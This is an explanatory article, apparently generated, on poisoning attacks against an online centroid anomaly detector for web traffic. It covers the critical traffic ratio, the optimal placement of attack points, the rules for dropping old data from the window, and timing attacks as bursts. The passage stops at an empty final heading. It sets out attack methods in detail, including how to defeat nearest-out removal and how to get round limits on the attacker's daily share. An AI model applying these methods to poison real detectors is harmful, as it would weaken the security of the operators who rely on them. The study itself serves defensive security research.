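# How much of the data must an attacker control to defeat a learning system?

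## What does it mean to measure an attack by the share of data it needs?

Many machine-learning systems keep learning after deployment. A spam filter retrains on each week's new mail and a network monitor on each day's traffic, because both keep changing. In a *poisoning attack*, an attacker supplies some of this new data, crafted so that the system later makes wrong decisions. Researchers measure the difficulty of such attacks in several ways, including the share of the incoming data that the attacker must supply. The smallest share at which the attacker can expect to succeed is the *critical traffic ratio*.

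The running example here is a web server, which receives HTTP requests, the messages browsers send to ask for pages. Occasionally a request contains an exploit, a sequence of bytes that makes a vulnerable program run the attacker's code. A filter that compares requests with a list of known exploits misses new ones, so the operator may add an *anomaly detector*, a program that learns what normal requests look like and raises an alarm at anything too different. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out how much traffic an attacker needs to mislead one simple detector of this type. Because normal traffic varies with the time of day, their detector updates its model of normal requests with every request it accepts as normal, and discards the rest.

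Discarding the rest stops the simplest attack, which is to send the exploit repeatedly until the detector learns to accept it. But a patient attacker can still change the detector gradually. Kloft and Laskov describe this in terms of file permissions. The attacker has no "write" permission, and so cannot change or delete the stored training data, but does have "append" permission, as does anyone who can send a request to a public server. The attacker sends requests that are harmless enough for the detector to accept but resemble the exploit a little more than ordinary traffic does. Each one slightly shifts what the detector treats as normal, until it accepts the exploit itself. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* gives another example, honeypots, which are decoy machines that collect malware for use as training data and so collect whatever an attacker chooses to send them.

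### What the attacker is after

An attacker might have goals other than letting one exploit through. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes, and *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) developed the scheme and illustrated it with spam filters.

The *influence* axis separates causative attacks, which alter the training data and include all poisoning, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and look for mistakes in the finished model. The *security violation* axis concerns the type of error. An integrity attack gets hostile input accepted, while an availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by getting harmless input rejected. The *specificity* axis runs from targeted attacks, which are aimed at one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which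 succeed by causing any of a large class of errors.

If a spam filter only counts single words, a spammer can rearrange the words of a planned sales pitch into an innocent-looking message and send that first. The filter learns to associate those words with legitimate mail, and the real pitch then gets through. This is a causative integrity attack, and it is targeted because it prepares the way for a single message. A merchant might do the reverse and send spam full of ordinary business vocabulary, so that a competitor's customers find their orders in the spam folder. That is a causative availability attack. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, later extended the scheme to privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the learner's answers to extract confidential information.

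Under this scheme, the attack on the web server is causative, targeted and directed at integrity. The classification matters because a share of data means little unless we know what the attacker can do with it. Getting one exploit accepted requires moving the detector's boundary past one point, while making a spam filter useless requires spoiling its decisions on a large part of all mail. There is no reason to expect the two tasks to need the same percentage, even against the same learner.

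### What the attacker has to spend

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) distinguishes between an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, which includes how many training samples the attacker controls. Effort is part of capability, and studies measure it in units that can't be converted into one another without more information.

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues measured an attack by the number of crafted inputs, or attack points, needed to move the detector a given distance. Huang and colleagues plotted the damage to a spam filter called SpamBayes against the percentage of the training set that the attacker controlled. The same paper measures an attack on a detector of unusual traffic volumes in a backbone network by the amount of extra traffic ("chaff") and, for a slower version of the attack, by the number of weeks it takes. All of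 these forms of effort can cost the attacker money. Kloft and Laskov remark that the bandwidth needed to hold a given share of the traffic on a highly visible site would probably cost an attacker too much, but they don't estimate the amount.

Attacks on a finished model are measured instead by the number of queries the attacker sends to it. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) study the smallest number of queries an attacker needs to reliably cause half the errors it could cause with full knowledge of the model. They prove lower bounds on that number for some learners.

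For a learner that retrains continually, a count of the attacker's points is incomplete because their effect also depends on how much honest data arrives with them. A thousand crafted requests may be most of what a detector learns from on a quiet night, but on a busy afternoon they may be lost among a hundred thousand honest ones, which counteract their effect. Measuring the attacker's share of the data accounts for this competition, but not for duration. Controlling 10 per cent of the traffic for a month takes far more effort than doing so for an hour, yet the share is the same.

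### The centroid detector

Kloft and Laskov's detector is simple enough for exact mathematics. It first turns each request into a point in a space with many dimensions, one for each possible sequence of three bytes. The *centroid detector* then keeps the mean of its training points as a centre *c*,

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

and accepts a new point *x* if ||x − c|| ≤ r, that is, if its straight-line distance from the centre is no more than a radius *r*. The operator sets *r* by hand, and it does not change during the attack. The *window size n* is the number of training points on which the centre rests. A larger *n* makes the centre harder to move, since each new point then has a smaller weight in the mean.

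In two dimensions, the detector's boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the starting centre c₀. All but a few honest requests fall inside it. The *attack point A*, the exploit that the attacker wants the detector to accept, lies to the right of the circle, 1.18 from c₀ and therefore 0.18 beyond the edge. The attacker cannot move A or enlarge the circle, but can shift the circle to the right by placing points just inside its right-hand edge, which pull the mean in that direction. Once the circle has moved by 0.18, its edge touches A and the detector accepts the exploit as normal.

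Two quantities describe this picture. The *relative displacement D* is the distance that the centre has travelled towards A, in units of r. If a is the direction from c₀ to A (a vector of length 1), then after *i* steps

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r.

The dot product picks out the movement towards A and ignores the rest: a centre that has drifted 0.1 radii towards A and 0.3 radii sideways has D = 0.1. The *required displacement D\** is the length of the initial gap, in the same units:

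D\* = ||A − c₀|| / r − 1,

which is 0.18 in the drawing. The attack succeeds when D reaches D\*. Strictly, this holds only if the centre has moved in a straight line, because any sideways drift leaves A slightly outside the circle at that moment. In Kloft and Laskov's model the honest points have their mean at c₀, so they cause no sideways drift on average.

The *traffic ratio ν* (nu) is the attacker's share of all new training data. Kloft and Laskov assume that each new point independently comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise honest. An attacker with ν = 0.1 may by chance supply 15 of the next 100 points, so their results concern the expected displacement. The critical traffic ratio, ν_crit, is the smallest ν at which the expected displacement reaches D\*.

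The last quantity is the *false-positive rate α*, the share of innocent points that the detector rejects. The attack raises α because innocent points on the left begin to fall outside the circle as it slides to the right. An operator can further constrain the attacker by stopping the updates when α exceeds a set limit.

The share ν is a fraction of all traffic, including the attack. The attacker must send ν / (1 − ν) requests for each honest one, which is about 0.176 when ν = 0.15. On a server with 10,000 honest requests a day, an attacker who needs 15 per cent must send about 1,765 requests. One who mistakes ν for the ratio of attack to honest requests would send only 1,500, which is 13 per cent of the traffic. The share and the ratio are nearly equal at 1 per cent, but the gap grows quickly. An attacker needs one request for each honest one to make up half the traffic, and nine to make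 up 90 per cent.

ν is the attacker's share of new points, whereas the SpamBayes percentages refer to the stored training set. If a detector starts with a clean window and 15 per cent of its new points then come from an attacker, the window at first contains almost no poisoned data.

### Why measure it with a proof?

Kloft and Laskov argue that "security guarantees cannot be established experimentally". Their objection applies to estimating the critical ratio by attacking the detector with 1 per cent of the traffic, then 2 per cent, and noting where it fails. A test on a sample of typical data estimates average performance well, but security depends on what could happen, including attacks that nobody has yet tried. Even if a detector survives every attack in the laboratory at 10 per cent of the traffic, a cleverer attacker may still defeat it at 5 per cent.

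Biggio and colleagues make a related point about standard testing methods. These draw the training and test data from one collection and assume that future data will follow the same distribution, but an attacker can break that assumption. Their remedy is further experiments, in which designers simulate the attacks they consider plausible before deploying the system. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, since one successful attack shows that a system is insecure. However, it has the gap that Kloft and Laskov describe when it is used to show that a system is secure. Barreno and colleagues had already warned in 2006 that rating learners by their resistance to one type of attack would set off an arms race, with attackers moving on to types that the tests did not include.

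A proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, tried or untried. What such a proof has to contain is the subject of Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*. Their framework, as Kloft and Laskov set it out in 2012, has four steps:

1. *Formalise the learner and the attack.* The analyst writes down how the detector updates its centre, what the attacker wants and what the attacker knows. For the web server, Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current position of the centre, because anyone who can observe similar traffic can compute nearly the same centre.
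2. *State the constraints.* These may include the share of traffic, the number of extra points, the size of any manipulation, or the rate of false alarms that the attacker must not exceed.
3. *Find the optimal attack.* Among everything that the constraints allow, the analyst looks for the attack that gains most, by proof or by numerical optimisation. Against the centroid detector this is at each step a point on the edge of the circle, exactly in the direction of A. Kloft and Laskov call an attack *greedy-optimal* if it moves the centre as far as possible at every single step.
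4. *Bound the gain.* The analyst calculates how far even this attack can get. Depending on the problem, the result may be a displacement, a probability of success or a number of steps.

When in doubt, an analyst should assume the attacker is too strong rather than too weak. Kloft and Laskov let their attacker place points anywhere inside the circle, although some of those points may not correspond to any valid HTTP request. They argue that only underestimating the attacker would endanger the result, though their assumption may exaggerate the danger. They analyze one attack and one algorithm at a time because they think an analysis covering every attack in every circumstance would be of little use. They do not claim to have settled the security of machine learning in general.

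### From a limit on gain to a minimum of effort

The fourth step produces an *upper bound on gain*: with this much effort, no attacker gets further than that. A defender usually wants to know the reverse, the least effort that could be enough, and the same proof supplies it. Suppose somebody has proved that *m* attack points move the centre by at most m/1000 radii. An exploit with D\* = 0.18 then needs at least 180 points, because 179 points move the centre by 0.179 radii at best. More generally, if an effort *e* gives a displacement of at most G(e), and G increases with e, then success requires G(e) ≥ D\*, and therefore

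e ≥ G⁻¹(D\*).

This is a *lower bound on effort*. Barreno and colleagues used the inversion in 2006 to get a minimum number of points. Kloft and Laskov used it to get a minimum share of traffic, which is D\* / (1 + D\*) when the false-positive rate is negligible.

A lower bound on effort guarantees that any attack using less effort will fail, but not that the stated effort will suffice. Showing that a given effort suffices takes a working attack, which sets an upper bound on the critical ratio. If a theorem rules out success with less than 5 per cent of the traffic, and the best known attack succeeds with 20 per cent, then the critical ratio is between 5 and 20 per cent. These two figures alone don't show whether the learner is more robust than the theorem guarantees or whether a better attack remains undiscovered.

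A bound is *tight* when a known attack reaches or nearly reaches it, which leaves little room for such doubt. The framework's third step, finding the optimal attack, matters so much because an analyst who knows that attack and can calculate exactly what it achieves gets both the guarantee and a working attack from one calculation. For most learners, nobody has found the optimal attack. Laskov and Kloft also checked by experiment that their bounds were tight. Experiments can show this because a single attack that comes close to the limit is enough.

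The usefulness of even a tight bound depends on the model behind it. In the simplest model from Barreno and colleagues in 2006, the detector started with no honest data. The attacker's first point could then shift the centre by a whole radius, and the bound on effort fell to one point or less for any goal within that distance. That bound is correct for the model but useless to an operator whose detector has already learned from thousands of honest requests. When Barreno and colleagues started the detector with *N* honest points, the minimum effort became a multiple of *N*.

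## How many injected points does an attacker need when nothing limits their share?

Suppose that from some moment on every new point comes from the attacker, so that ν = 1. No honest data then arrive to pull the centre back, so this case shows how well the detector resists on its own, although a real web server would still have some honest visitors during an attack. The attacker's effort here is the number of points they must inject, which depends mostly on whether the detector ever forgets old data.

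### Where to put each point

Only points within r of the current centre have any effect, since the detector discards the rest. Write such a point as x = c + b, where b is the step from the centre to the point and ||b|| ≤ r. If the centre afterwards rests on m points, including the new one, it moves by b/m. Only the part of this movement that leads towards A helps the attacker, so D grows by

(b · a) / (m r).

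The dot product b · a is the length of b times the cosine of the angle between b and a. It is largest when b has the full length r and points straight at A, which makes the best point

x = c + r a.

This point lies on the edge of the circle, on the line from the centre to A, and it adds 1/m to D. A point halfway to the edge adds half as much, and so does a point on the edge but 60 degrees off the line.

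The attack is greedy-optimal by construction. Kloft and Laskov note that it is also the best attack over the whole sequence when the detector keeps all its data. The most a point can add does not depend on where the earlier points were placed, so taking the maximum at every step loses nothing later. The centre also moves in a straight line towards A, so the attack succeeds exactly when D reaches D\*.

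Kloft and Laskov report that when no valid request corresponds to the ideal point, an attacker can build requests close enough to it for the attack to work, but this multiplies the number of points needed by a moderate constant factor.

### A detector that keeps everything

Take a detector that has learned from n honest points and never removes any data. The k-th attack point brings the total to n + k, so

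Dₖ = Dₖ₋₁ + 1/(n + k), with D₀ = 0,

and after i attack points

Dᵢ = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i).

Each term is smaller than the one before, because a point on the edge counts for less as the data accumulate. To get a formula from the sum, compare it with the area under the curve 1/x. The term 1/(n+k) is the area of a rectangle of width 1 that fits under the curve between n+k−1 and n+k. All i rectangles together fit under the curve between n and n+i, where the area is ln(n+i) − ln(n). Hence

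Dᵢ ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Kloft and Laskov derive the same bound using the harmonic series. Rounding up makes the bound only slightly loose. If n = 1,000, then 1,000 attack points move the centre by 0.6929 radii, and the bound is 0.6931.

The attacker needs Dᵢ ≥ D\*. Solving for i gives

i ≥ n (exp(D\*) − 1).

The detector's total data must grow from n points to at least n · exp(D\*). Each additional radius of distance multiplies that minimum by e, about 2.72, and when D\* is large the attacker must supply nearly all of the increase. Kloft and Laskov call this result "surprisingly optimistic", which is fair for a detector under the attacker's complete control.

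### Nelson and Joseph's original result

The exponential law predates this proof. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the first analysis to Blaine Nelson's 2005 master's thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Anthony Joseph. They use the term hypersphere, meaning a sphere in any number of dimensions, but the detector is the same.

According to Nelson (2010), *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, the question arose from a system that he and his colleagues had built to recognise virus-infected computers by their outgoing email. While designing it, they never considered that somebody might contaminate the training data. The system's first stage was an anomaly detector called a one-class support vector machine. Nelson analysed the sphere instead because its mathematics was easier, and hoped to extend the results to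 the support vector machine. In 2010 he wrote that nobody had yet done so.

His model differs from Kloft and Laskov's in that the detector retrains in batches, for example once a night. Between retrainings the centre stands still, so all the attack points of one night go to the same best spot on the edge. Suppose the stock of data grows from Mₜ₋₁ to Mₜ points on night t. The new points make up a fraction 1 − Mₜ₋₁/Mₜ of the stock, and since each of them lies one radius ahead of the centre, the centre moves by that fraction of a radius. One retraining can never move it by a full radius, however many points the attacker sends. Over T nights the displacement is

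D = T − (M₀/M₁ + M₁/M₂ + … + M_T₋₁/M_T),

where M₀ = n is the honest data at the start.

The attacker must now decide how to spread the points over the nights. Adding too many early makes the centre harder to move later. The total number of injected points fixes M₀/M_T, which is the product of the ratios in the bracket. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so the best schedule enlarges the stock by the same factor every night. Nelson reached this schedule indirectly, through a puzzle about stacking T blocks so that they stick out as far as possible over an edge. Each block represents one retraining, its mass is the number of points added, and the honest data become an extra weight on the outer end of the top block.

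If we allow fractions of a point, the best schedule leads to

i ≥ n [(1 − D\*/T)^(−T) − 1],

provided that T is greater than D\*. As T grows, the right-hand side falls towards n (exp(D\*) − 1), the bound for a detector that updates after every point. An attacker who wants to cover five radii in ten nights has to double the stock every night, which moves the centre by half a radius each time and takes 1,023n points in all. Thirty nights bring this down to about 236n. No amount of patience brings it below about 147n, because the exponential growth remains even when the number of retrainings is unlimited.

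Joseph and Nelson later returned to the subject with two co-authors in their book *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Its chapter on the hypersphere covers the block-stacking problem without and then with a time limit, followed by detectors that replace old data and attackers who control only part of the new data. Kloft and Laskov had already extended the model in both of these ways. Nelson considered both extensions necessary, calling his retraining policy and his assumption that the attacker controls all data unrealistic.

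### A detector with a fixed window

When the window size n is fixed, each accepted point x pushes an old one out, and the centre moves by

c′ = c + (x − x_old) / n.

The simplest removal rule, *average-out*, takes away the centre itself, as though the window contained a point lying exactly at the mean. Then x_old = c, and the program needs to store nothing but the position of the centre. The best attack point is still c + r a. It now adds 1/n at every step, however long the attack has gone on, so

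Dᵢ = i/n,

and the attacker needs i = n D\* points. This is an equation and not only a bound.

The number of points needed no longer grows exponentially because the steps no longer shrink. Each update under average-out multiplies the weight of all older data by 1 − 1/n. The original honest data have only about 37 per cent of their initial weight after n further points, and less than 1 per cent after 5n. A detector that keeps all its data retains those honest points, and they continue to limit how far each new point can move it.

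How much the ballast is worth depends on the distance:

| Required displacement D\* | Points needed if the detector keeps all data | Points needed with a fixed window (average-out) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.179 | 0.196n | 0.179n |
| 0.5 | 0.65n | 0.5n |
| 1 | 1.72n | n |
| 2 | 6.39n | 2n |
| 5 | 147n | 5n |

For an exploit at D\* = 0.179, the exponential law gives almost no protection. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 196 requests instead of the 179 needed under the linear law, and at one request per second either attack takes about three minutes. For small D\*, exp(D\*) − 1 is close to D\* + D\*²/2, so the attacker needs only about 9 per cent more requests here. At D\* = 5 and the same n, the attacker needs about 147,000 requests under the exponential law and 5,000 under the linear one, a factor of 29. An exploit just beyond the boundary needs few requests under either law, so the exponential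 law helps only against exploits that look very different from normal traffic.

### Which point should leave the window?

A defender could try to recover some of the lost protection by choosing more carefully what to forget. Kloft and Laskov examine three alternatives to average-out, all of which require the program to store the whole window.

*Random-out* removes a point picked at random. The average position of such a point is the centre, so on average the rule has the same effect as average-out, and Kloft and Laskov obtain an expected displacement of i/n. In a single step, the centre moves further than average when the rule removes an honest point from the far side of the circle, and less far when it removes one of the attacker's earlier points.

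*Oldest-out* removes the point that arrived first. Kloft and Laskov consider it essentially equivalent to average-out, because the attacker's moves don't affect which point leaves in either case. Growth is linear under both rules, but the rate under oldest-out is worse for the defender. Once only attack points are left in the window, the centre is their mean, and each of them lies one radius ahead of where the centre was when it arrived. The centre is therefore one radius ahead of its own average position over those arrival times. Under oldest-out, the points in the window are on average about n/2 steps old, so the centre advances one radius every n/2 steps. Under average-out and random-out, some points stay for a long time, so the mean age is about n steps and the centre takes n steps to advance one radius. Including the start of the attack, when honest points are still leaving, the attacker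 needs about 2.7n points to reach an attack point at D\* = 5 under oldest-out, compared with 5n under average-out.

*Nearest-out*, which removes the stored point closest to the new one, looks the most promising. If an attacker keeps sending the same point on the edge of the circle, the first copy replaces a nearby legitimate point and moves the centre a little. The second copy replaces the first, so the centre does not move. Because similar points replace each other, the window should stay diverse and the attacker's points should never accumulate.

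The attacker can get around this by choosing what to replace. A new point x that pushes out a stored point xⱼ moves the centre by (x − xⱼ)/n, so the attacker wants x to lie as far ahead of xⱼ as possible while xⱼ is still its nearest neighbour. The region in which xⱼ is the nearest stored point is called its Voronoi cell, and the cells of all n points divide up the space. At each step, the attacker

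1. finds for every stored point the place in its cell, and inside the circle, that lies furthest in the direction of A;
2. compares the n candidates and sends the one with the largest gain over the point it replaces.

The first step is an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints for the walls of the cell and one quadratic constraint for the circle. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. As the circle moves, the cell of a stored point may end up entirely outside it. No accepted point can then replace that stored point, which stays in the window permanently and holds the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the attacker replace such a point before its cell leaves the circle, even if another replacement would gain more at that moment.

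### The nearest-out simulation

Nobody has a formula for how far this attack gets, so Kloft and Laskov simulated it. They drew a window of n = 100 points from a Gaussian distribution with unit covariance, in 2 to 100 dimensions. They set the radius so that the detector would reject at most 0.1 per cent of innocent points, picked a random direction for the attack, and let the attacker send 500 points, five times the window size. They averaged the results over 10 runs.

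The displacement grew linearly in the number of points, as it does under the other rules for a fixed window. In low dimensions nearest-out slowed the attacker, and the centre moved about as far in those 500 steps as that of a detector that keeps all its data. As the dimension increased, the slope rose roughly with its logarithm, and in high dimensions nearest-out did worse than plain average-out. Kloft and Laskov found that raising the dimension beyond the number of stored points doesn't help the attacker.

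The distances between points explain much of this. In two dimensions, 100 Gaussian points lie close together near the centre, typically a few hundredths of the radius from their nearest neighbours. The cells there are small, so a new point can't be placed far ahead of the one it replaces. In 100 dimensions, two points drawn from the same distribution are typically about 14 units apart, while the radius is only about 12. Even the nearest neighbour of a new point is far away, so the attacker has room for a long step in every cell. Kloft and Laskov make the same argument in terms of volume, which grows exponentially with the dimension and makes the cells larger.

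Nearest-out is designed to preserve diversity, but it can be worse than average-out. Average-out always removes a point at the centre, which limits each step to 1/n. A step can be longer only if the removed point lies behind the centre, on the side away from A. Under nearest-out, the attacker has some influence over which point is removed, and can use it to remove the honest points that hold the centre back most.

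The simulation shows that nearest-out is not a defence in high dimensions, but it is much weaker evidence that the rule is safe in low dimensions. Kloft and Laskov optimise the attack only one step at a time, because the full sequence is hard to analyse, and an attacker who plans further ahead might do better. The simulated data is also Gaussian, and web traffic is not. A detector that counts three-byte sequences works in a space of more than 16 million dimensions, far more than the number of points in any window, although real requests probably fill only a small part of that space. Kloft and Laskov also experimented with real HTTP traffic.

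### What it costs to keep all data

Of the detectors considered here, only one that keeps every past point in its mean makes the attacker's effort grow exponentially. It needs little storage, only the current mean and a count. The drawback is that it also adapts slowly to honest changes in the data, because they move the mean in the same way an attack does.

Suppose a detector has learned from a year of traffic when the operator redesigns the website, and the mean of honest requests shifts to a new point inside the circle. If the detector keeps all data and the volume of traffic stays the same, its centre moves halfway to the new mean in the first year after the redesign and takes nine years to cover 90 per cent of the distance. An average-out detector whose window corresponds to a month of traffic covers the same 90 per cent in about ten weeks. If the change is so large that the new requests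 fall outside the circle, the detector discards them and learns nothing from them.

Nelson acknowledged in describing his own result that the detector becomes less able to adapt to ordinary shifts as it accumulates data, which he thought made it considerably less useful. Kloft and Laskov say that memorising everything defeats the main purpose of an online algorithm. An operator who chose this detector for its security would be relying on the same loss of adaptability that keeps it from doing its job.

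Their compromise is a fixed but large window. Doubling the window size n doubles the number of points the attacker needs, but it also doubles the time the detector takes to follow an honest change, so the operator must trade resistance to attack against speed of adaptation. As long as the attacker supplies all the data, no finite window makes the attack impossible, because D = i/n and the centre keeps moving as the attacker adds points. Kloft and Laskov regard full control of the data as too pessimistic an assumption, because a deployed detector normally goes on receiving honest data as well.

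## What share of the traffic does an attacker need when honest data keep arriving?

Honest visitors to a public server keep sending requests during an attack. Once the attacker has moved the centre, each honest request tends to pull it back towards its starting point. Kloft and Laskov prove that this pull limits how far the attacker can move the centre on average, even if the attack never ends, and that the limit depends only on the attacker's share of the traffic.

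### The model

The detector has a fixed window of n points and uses the average-out rule. Each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν. The honest points are independent draws from one distribution, which need not be known but must not change during the attack.

Kloft and Laskov also assume that the mean of the honest points is the original centre c₀, and that the detector accepts all of these points, even those outside the circle after it has moved. They call the second assumption "rather artificial" in their 2010 technical report. This assumption favours the defender, because the honest points that a shifted circle would exclude lie on the side away from A, where they pull the centre back hardest. Kloft and Laskov drop it later, when they add a limit on the false-positive rate.

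The theorem assumes average-out because it is the easiest rule to analyse. Random-out gives the same result on average, but the theorem does not cover nearest-out.

The best attack point is still c + r a, on the edge of the circle in the direction of A. The attacker can't affect the honest points, so they can only try to move the centre as far as possible with each attack point. For any given sequence of arrivals, a centre that is further ahead now will also be further ahead after the next point, so the greedy-optimal attack also gives the largest displacement at every later time.

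### Where the push and the pull balance

We measure length in units of r and place the origin at c₀, so D is the centre's position along the line towards A. An attack point lies one radius ahead of the centre and moves it forward by 1/n. An honest point x moves it by (x · a − D)/n, where x · a is the point's position along the line. That position is 0 on average, so honest points move the centre back by D/n on average.

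At the start D is 0 and the honest points have no net effect. As the centre advances, their pull grows in proportion to D, while the push from an attack point remains 1/n. With ν = 0.14, a hundred arrivals contain on average 14 pushes of 1/n and 86 pulls of D/n. These cancel when D = 14/86, or about 0.163, and the centre then stops advancing. In general it stops when

ν = (1 − ν) D, that is, when D = ν / (1 − ν).

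The same reasoning gives the whole course of the attack. The expected change in D at each arrival is (ν − (1 − ν)D)/n, and so

E(Dᵢ₊₁) = (1 − (1 − ν)/n) E(Dᵢ) + ν/n.

Write L for the limit ν/(1 − ν). Replacing ν in the last term by (1 − ν)L and rearranging gives

L − E(Dᵢ₊₁) = (1 − (1 − ν)/n) (L − E(Dᵢ)).

Every arrival therefore shrinks the remaining distance to the limit by the same factor. The distance is L at the beginning, so after i arrivals

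E(Dᵢ) = (1 − aᵢ) ν/(1 − ν), with aᵢ = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ.

Here aᵢ is the fraction of the distance still to go and is unrelated to the direction a. For large n it is close to exp(−(1 − ν) i/n). On average, the centre has covered 63 per cent of the distance to the limit after n/(1 − ν) arrivals and 95 per cent after three times as many.

An attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average. With 20 per cent the limit is a quarter of a radius, and with 50 per cent it is a whole radius. As the attacker's share ν approaches 1, the limit grows without bound and the formula becomes i/n, the result for an attacker who supplies all the data.

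### The critical ratio

The expected displacement can pass D\* only if ν/(1 − ν) is greater than D\*. Solving for ν gives the critical traffic ratio

ν_crit = D\* / (1 + D\*).

For an exploit at D\* = 0.179, ν_crit is 0.152, so the attacker needs a little over 15 per cent of the traffic. At exactly ν_crit, the expected displacement approaches D\* but never reaches it.

The formula is simpler when expressed as the number of attack points per honest point. This ratio is ν/(1 − ν), which is also the limit of the displacement, so its critical value is D\*. An attacker whose exploit lies 0.179 radii outside the boundary must send more than 179 requests for every 1,000 honest ones. An exploit one radius outside requires as many attack requests as honest ones, and an exploit five radii outside requires five times as many, or 83 per cent of all traffic. Michael Kearns and Ming Li found a formula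 of the same form for classifiers in 1993.

The window size does not affect ν_crit. A larger window weakens the attacker's points and the honest ones equally, so the attack takes longer but needs the same share of the traffic. The number of dimensions doesn't affect ν_crit either, because only movement along the line to A matters.

Kloft and Laskov's result for the mean displacement is an equation, and the greedy-optimal attack attains it. Within the model, no attack with a smaller share of the traffic can bring the expected displacement to D\*, and the greedy-optimal attack does so with any larger share. The bound is therefore tight, but only for the average.

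Readers who check the formula against the 2012 article will find a misprint. On page 3664 of the authors' copy (the journal numbers its pages differently), Kloft and Laskov write that the attack fails if ||A − c₀|| < ν/(1 − ν). The inequality points the wrong way, and the distance on its left runs to the centre of the circle instead of its edge. With r = 1 the correct condition for failure is

||A − c₀|| − 1 > ν / (1 − ν),

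which is the same as D\* > ν/(1 − ν), or ν < ν_crit. Taken literally, the printed condition would make distant exploits easier to get accepted than near ones. It could also hold only for an attacker with more than half the traffic, since A lies more than one radius from the centre. It is clearly a slip and affects none of their other results. Later in the same article they get the direction right in words, though they again measure the distance to the centre. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, the first published version of the work, had put it correctly: the attack fails if the attacker's share is below ν_crit.

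The assumption that honest traffic stays centred on c₀ matters more in practice. Suppose honest visitors change their habits during the attack and the mean of their traffic moves 0.05 radii towards A. The balance point moves by the same 0.05, so the attacker must provide only the remaining 0.129 of the required 0.179. The critical share falls from 15.2 to 11.4 per cent. A shift away from A would raise it.

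### How long the attack takes

An attacker above the critical share still has to wait for the centre to move. Setting E(Dᵢ) equal to D\* and solving for i gives, for large n,

i ≈ n/(1 − ν) · ln( L / (L − D\*) ), with L = ν/(1 − ν).

The logarithm becomes very large when L is only just above D\*, because the centre then has to approach its limit closely, and it slows down as it does so. With ν = 0.16 and D\* = 0.179, L is 0.1905. The ratio in the logarithm is 16.6, and the attack takes about 3.3n arrivals, of which about 0.54n are the attacker's. The same calculation for other shares gives:

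| Attacker's share ν | Arrivals until the expected displacement reaches 0.179 | Of which the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| 15.2% | 7.8n | 1.18n |
| 15.5% | 4.4n | 0.68n |
| 16% | 3.3n | 0.54n |
| 20% | 1.6n | 0.31n |
| 30% | 0.77n | 0.23n |
| 50% | 0.39n | 0.20n |
| 100% | 0.179n | 0.179n |

A slower attack may be less conspicuous, but it needs more attack points in total, because the honest requests that arrive in the meantime undo part of the progress. An attacker who supplies 16 per cent of the traffic needs three times as many points as one who supplies all of it.

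An attacker whose share of the traffic is above the threshold can succeed quickly. On a server with 10,000 honest requests a day and a window of 1,000 points, an attacker with a 16 per cent share sends about 1,900 requests a day. The attack needs about 540 in all, so the exploit gets through in under seven hours. A window of 10,000 points extends this to nearly three days. The share of traffic determines whether the attack can work on average, and the size of the window determines how much time the operator has to notice it.

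These figures assume that ν applies to every arrival, but an attacker who controls the timing can send requests in a burst. On the same server, an honest request arrives about every nine seconds. A program can send 179 requests between two honest ones, and ν is 1 for those few seconds. The centre then moves by 179/1,000 radii and the detector accepts the exploit, even though the attacker has sent less than 2 per cent of the day's traffic.

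This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that attack points arrive at random among the honest ones. But it means that a limit on the attacker's daily share gives less protection than the formula suggests. The operator has to limit the share over stretches much shorter than the window, or store a day's requests and let the detector learn from them in random order, which would spread out the burst. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing traffic for a day or so before training on it, though their purpose is to estimate the false-positive rate.

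### The same limit without forgetting

Kloft and Laskov call their limit "a much stronger security guarantee" than the exponential law for a detector that keeps all its data. But besides the detector's memory, the two results also differ in the attacker they assume, since the exponential law describes one who supplies every new point and the limit describes one who has to share the traffic with honest visitors. Kloft and Laskov do not work out what happens when a detector that keeps everything faces an attacker with a limited share, but the same method gives the answer.

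If such a detector starts with n honest points, the i-th arrival brings the total to n + i and therefore has a weight of 1/(n + i) instead of 1/n. Both the push and the pull have this smaller weight, so they still balance at D = ν/(1 − ν). The distance to the limit shrinks at the i-th arrival by the factor 1 − (1 − ν)/(n + i). Multiplying these factors together gives approximately

E(Dᵢ) ≈ (1 − (n/(n + i))^(1−ν)) ν/(1 − ν).

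When the detector keeps all its data, the centre approaches the same limit as before but much more slowly. The remaining distance falls as a power of the amount of data, whereas with a fixed window it falls exponentially. An attack that takes t·n arrivals against the fixed window takes about (exp(t) − 1)·n against the detector that keeps everything. For D\* = 0.179 and ν = 0.16, the attack takes about 27n arrivals instead of 3.3n, and 4.4n of the 27n are the attacker's. On the server with 10,000 honest requests a day and n = 1,000, it takes a little over two days instead of seven hours.

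The limits agree because the memory ends up holding the same mixture of points in each case. After a very long attack, almost all the stored points have arrived since it began. A share ν of them are the attacker's, and each of these lies one radius ahead of a centre that has nearly stopped moving. The honest points average to 0. The centre is the mean of all the stored points, so D = ν(D + 1), which again gives D = ν/(1 − ν). A detector with a fixed window reaches this mixture sooner because it discards the clean data from before the attack.

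Both detectors have the same limit when honest data keep arriving and no limit otherwise, so the limit comes from those data and not from the detector's memory. Keeping all the data only delays the attacker, and it makes the detector less adaptable, which is what made this detector unattractive to begin with.

### What an average leaves open

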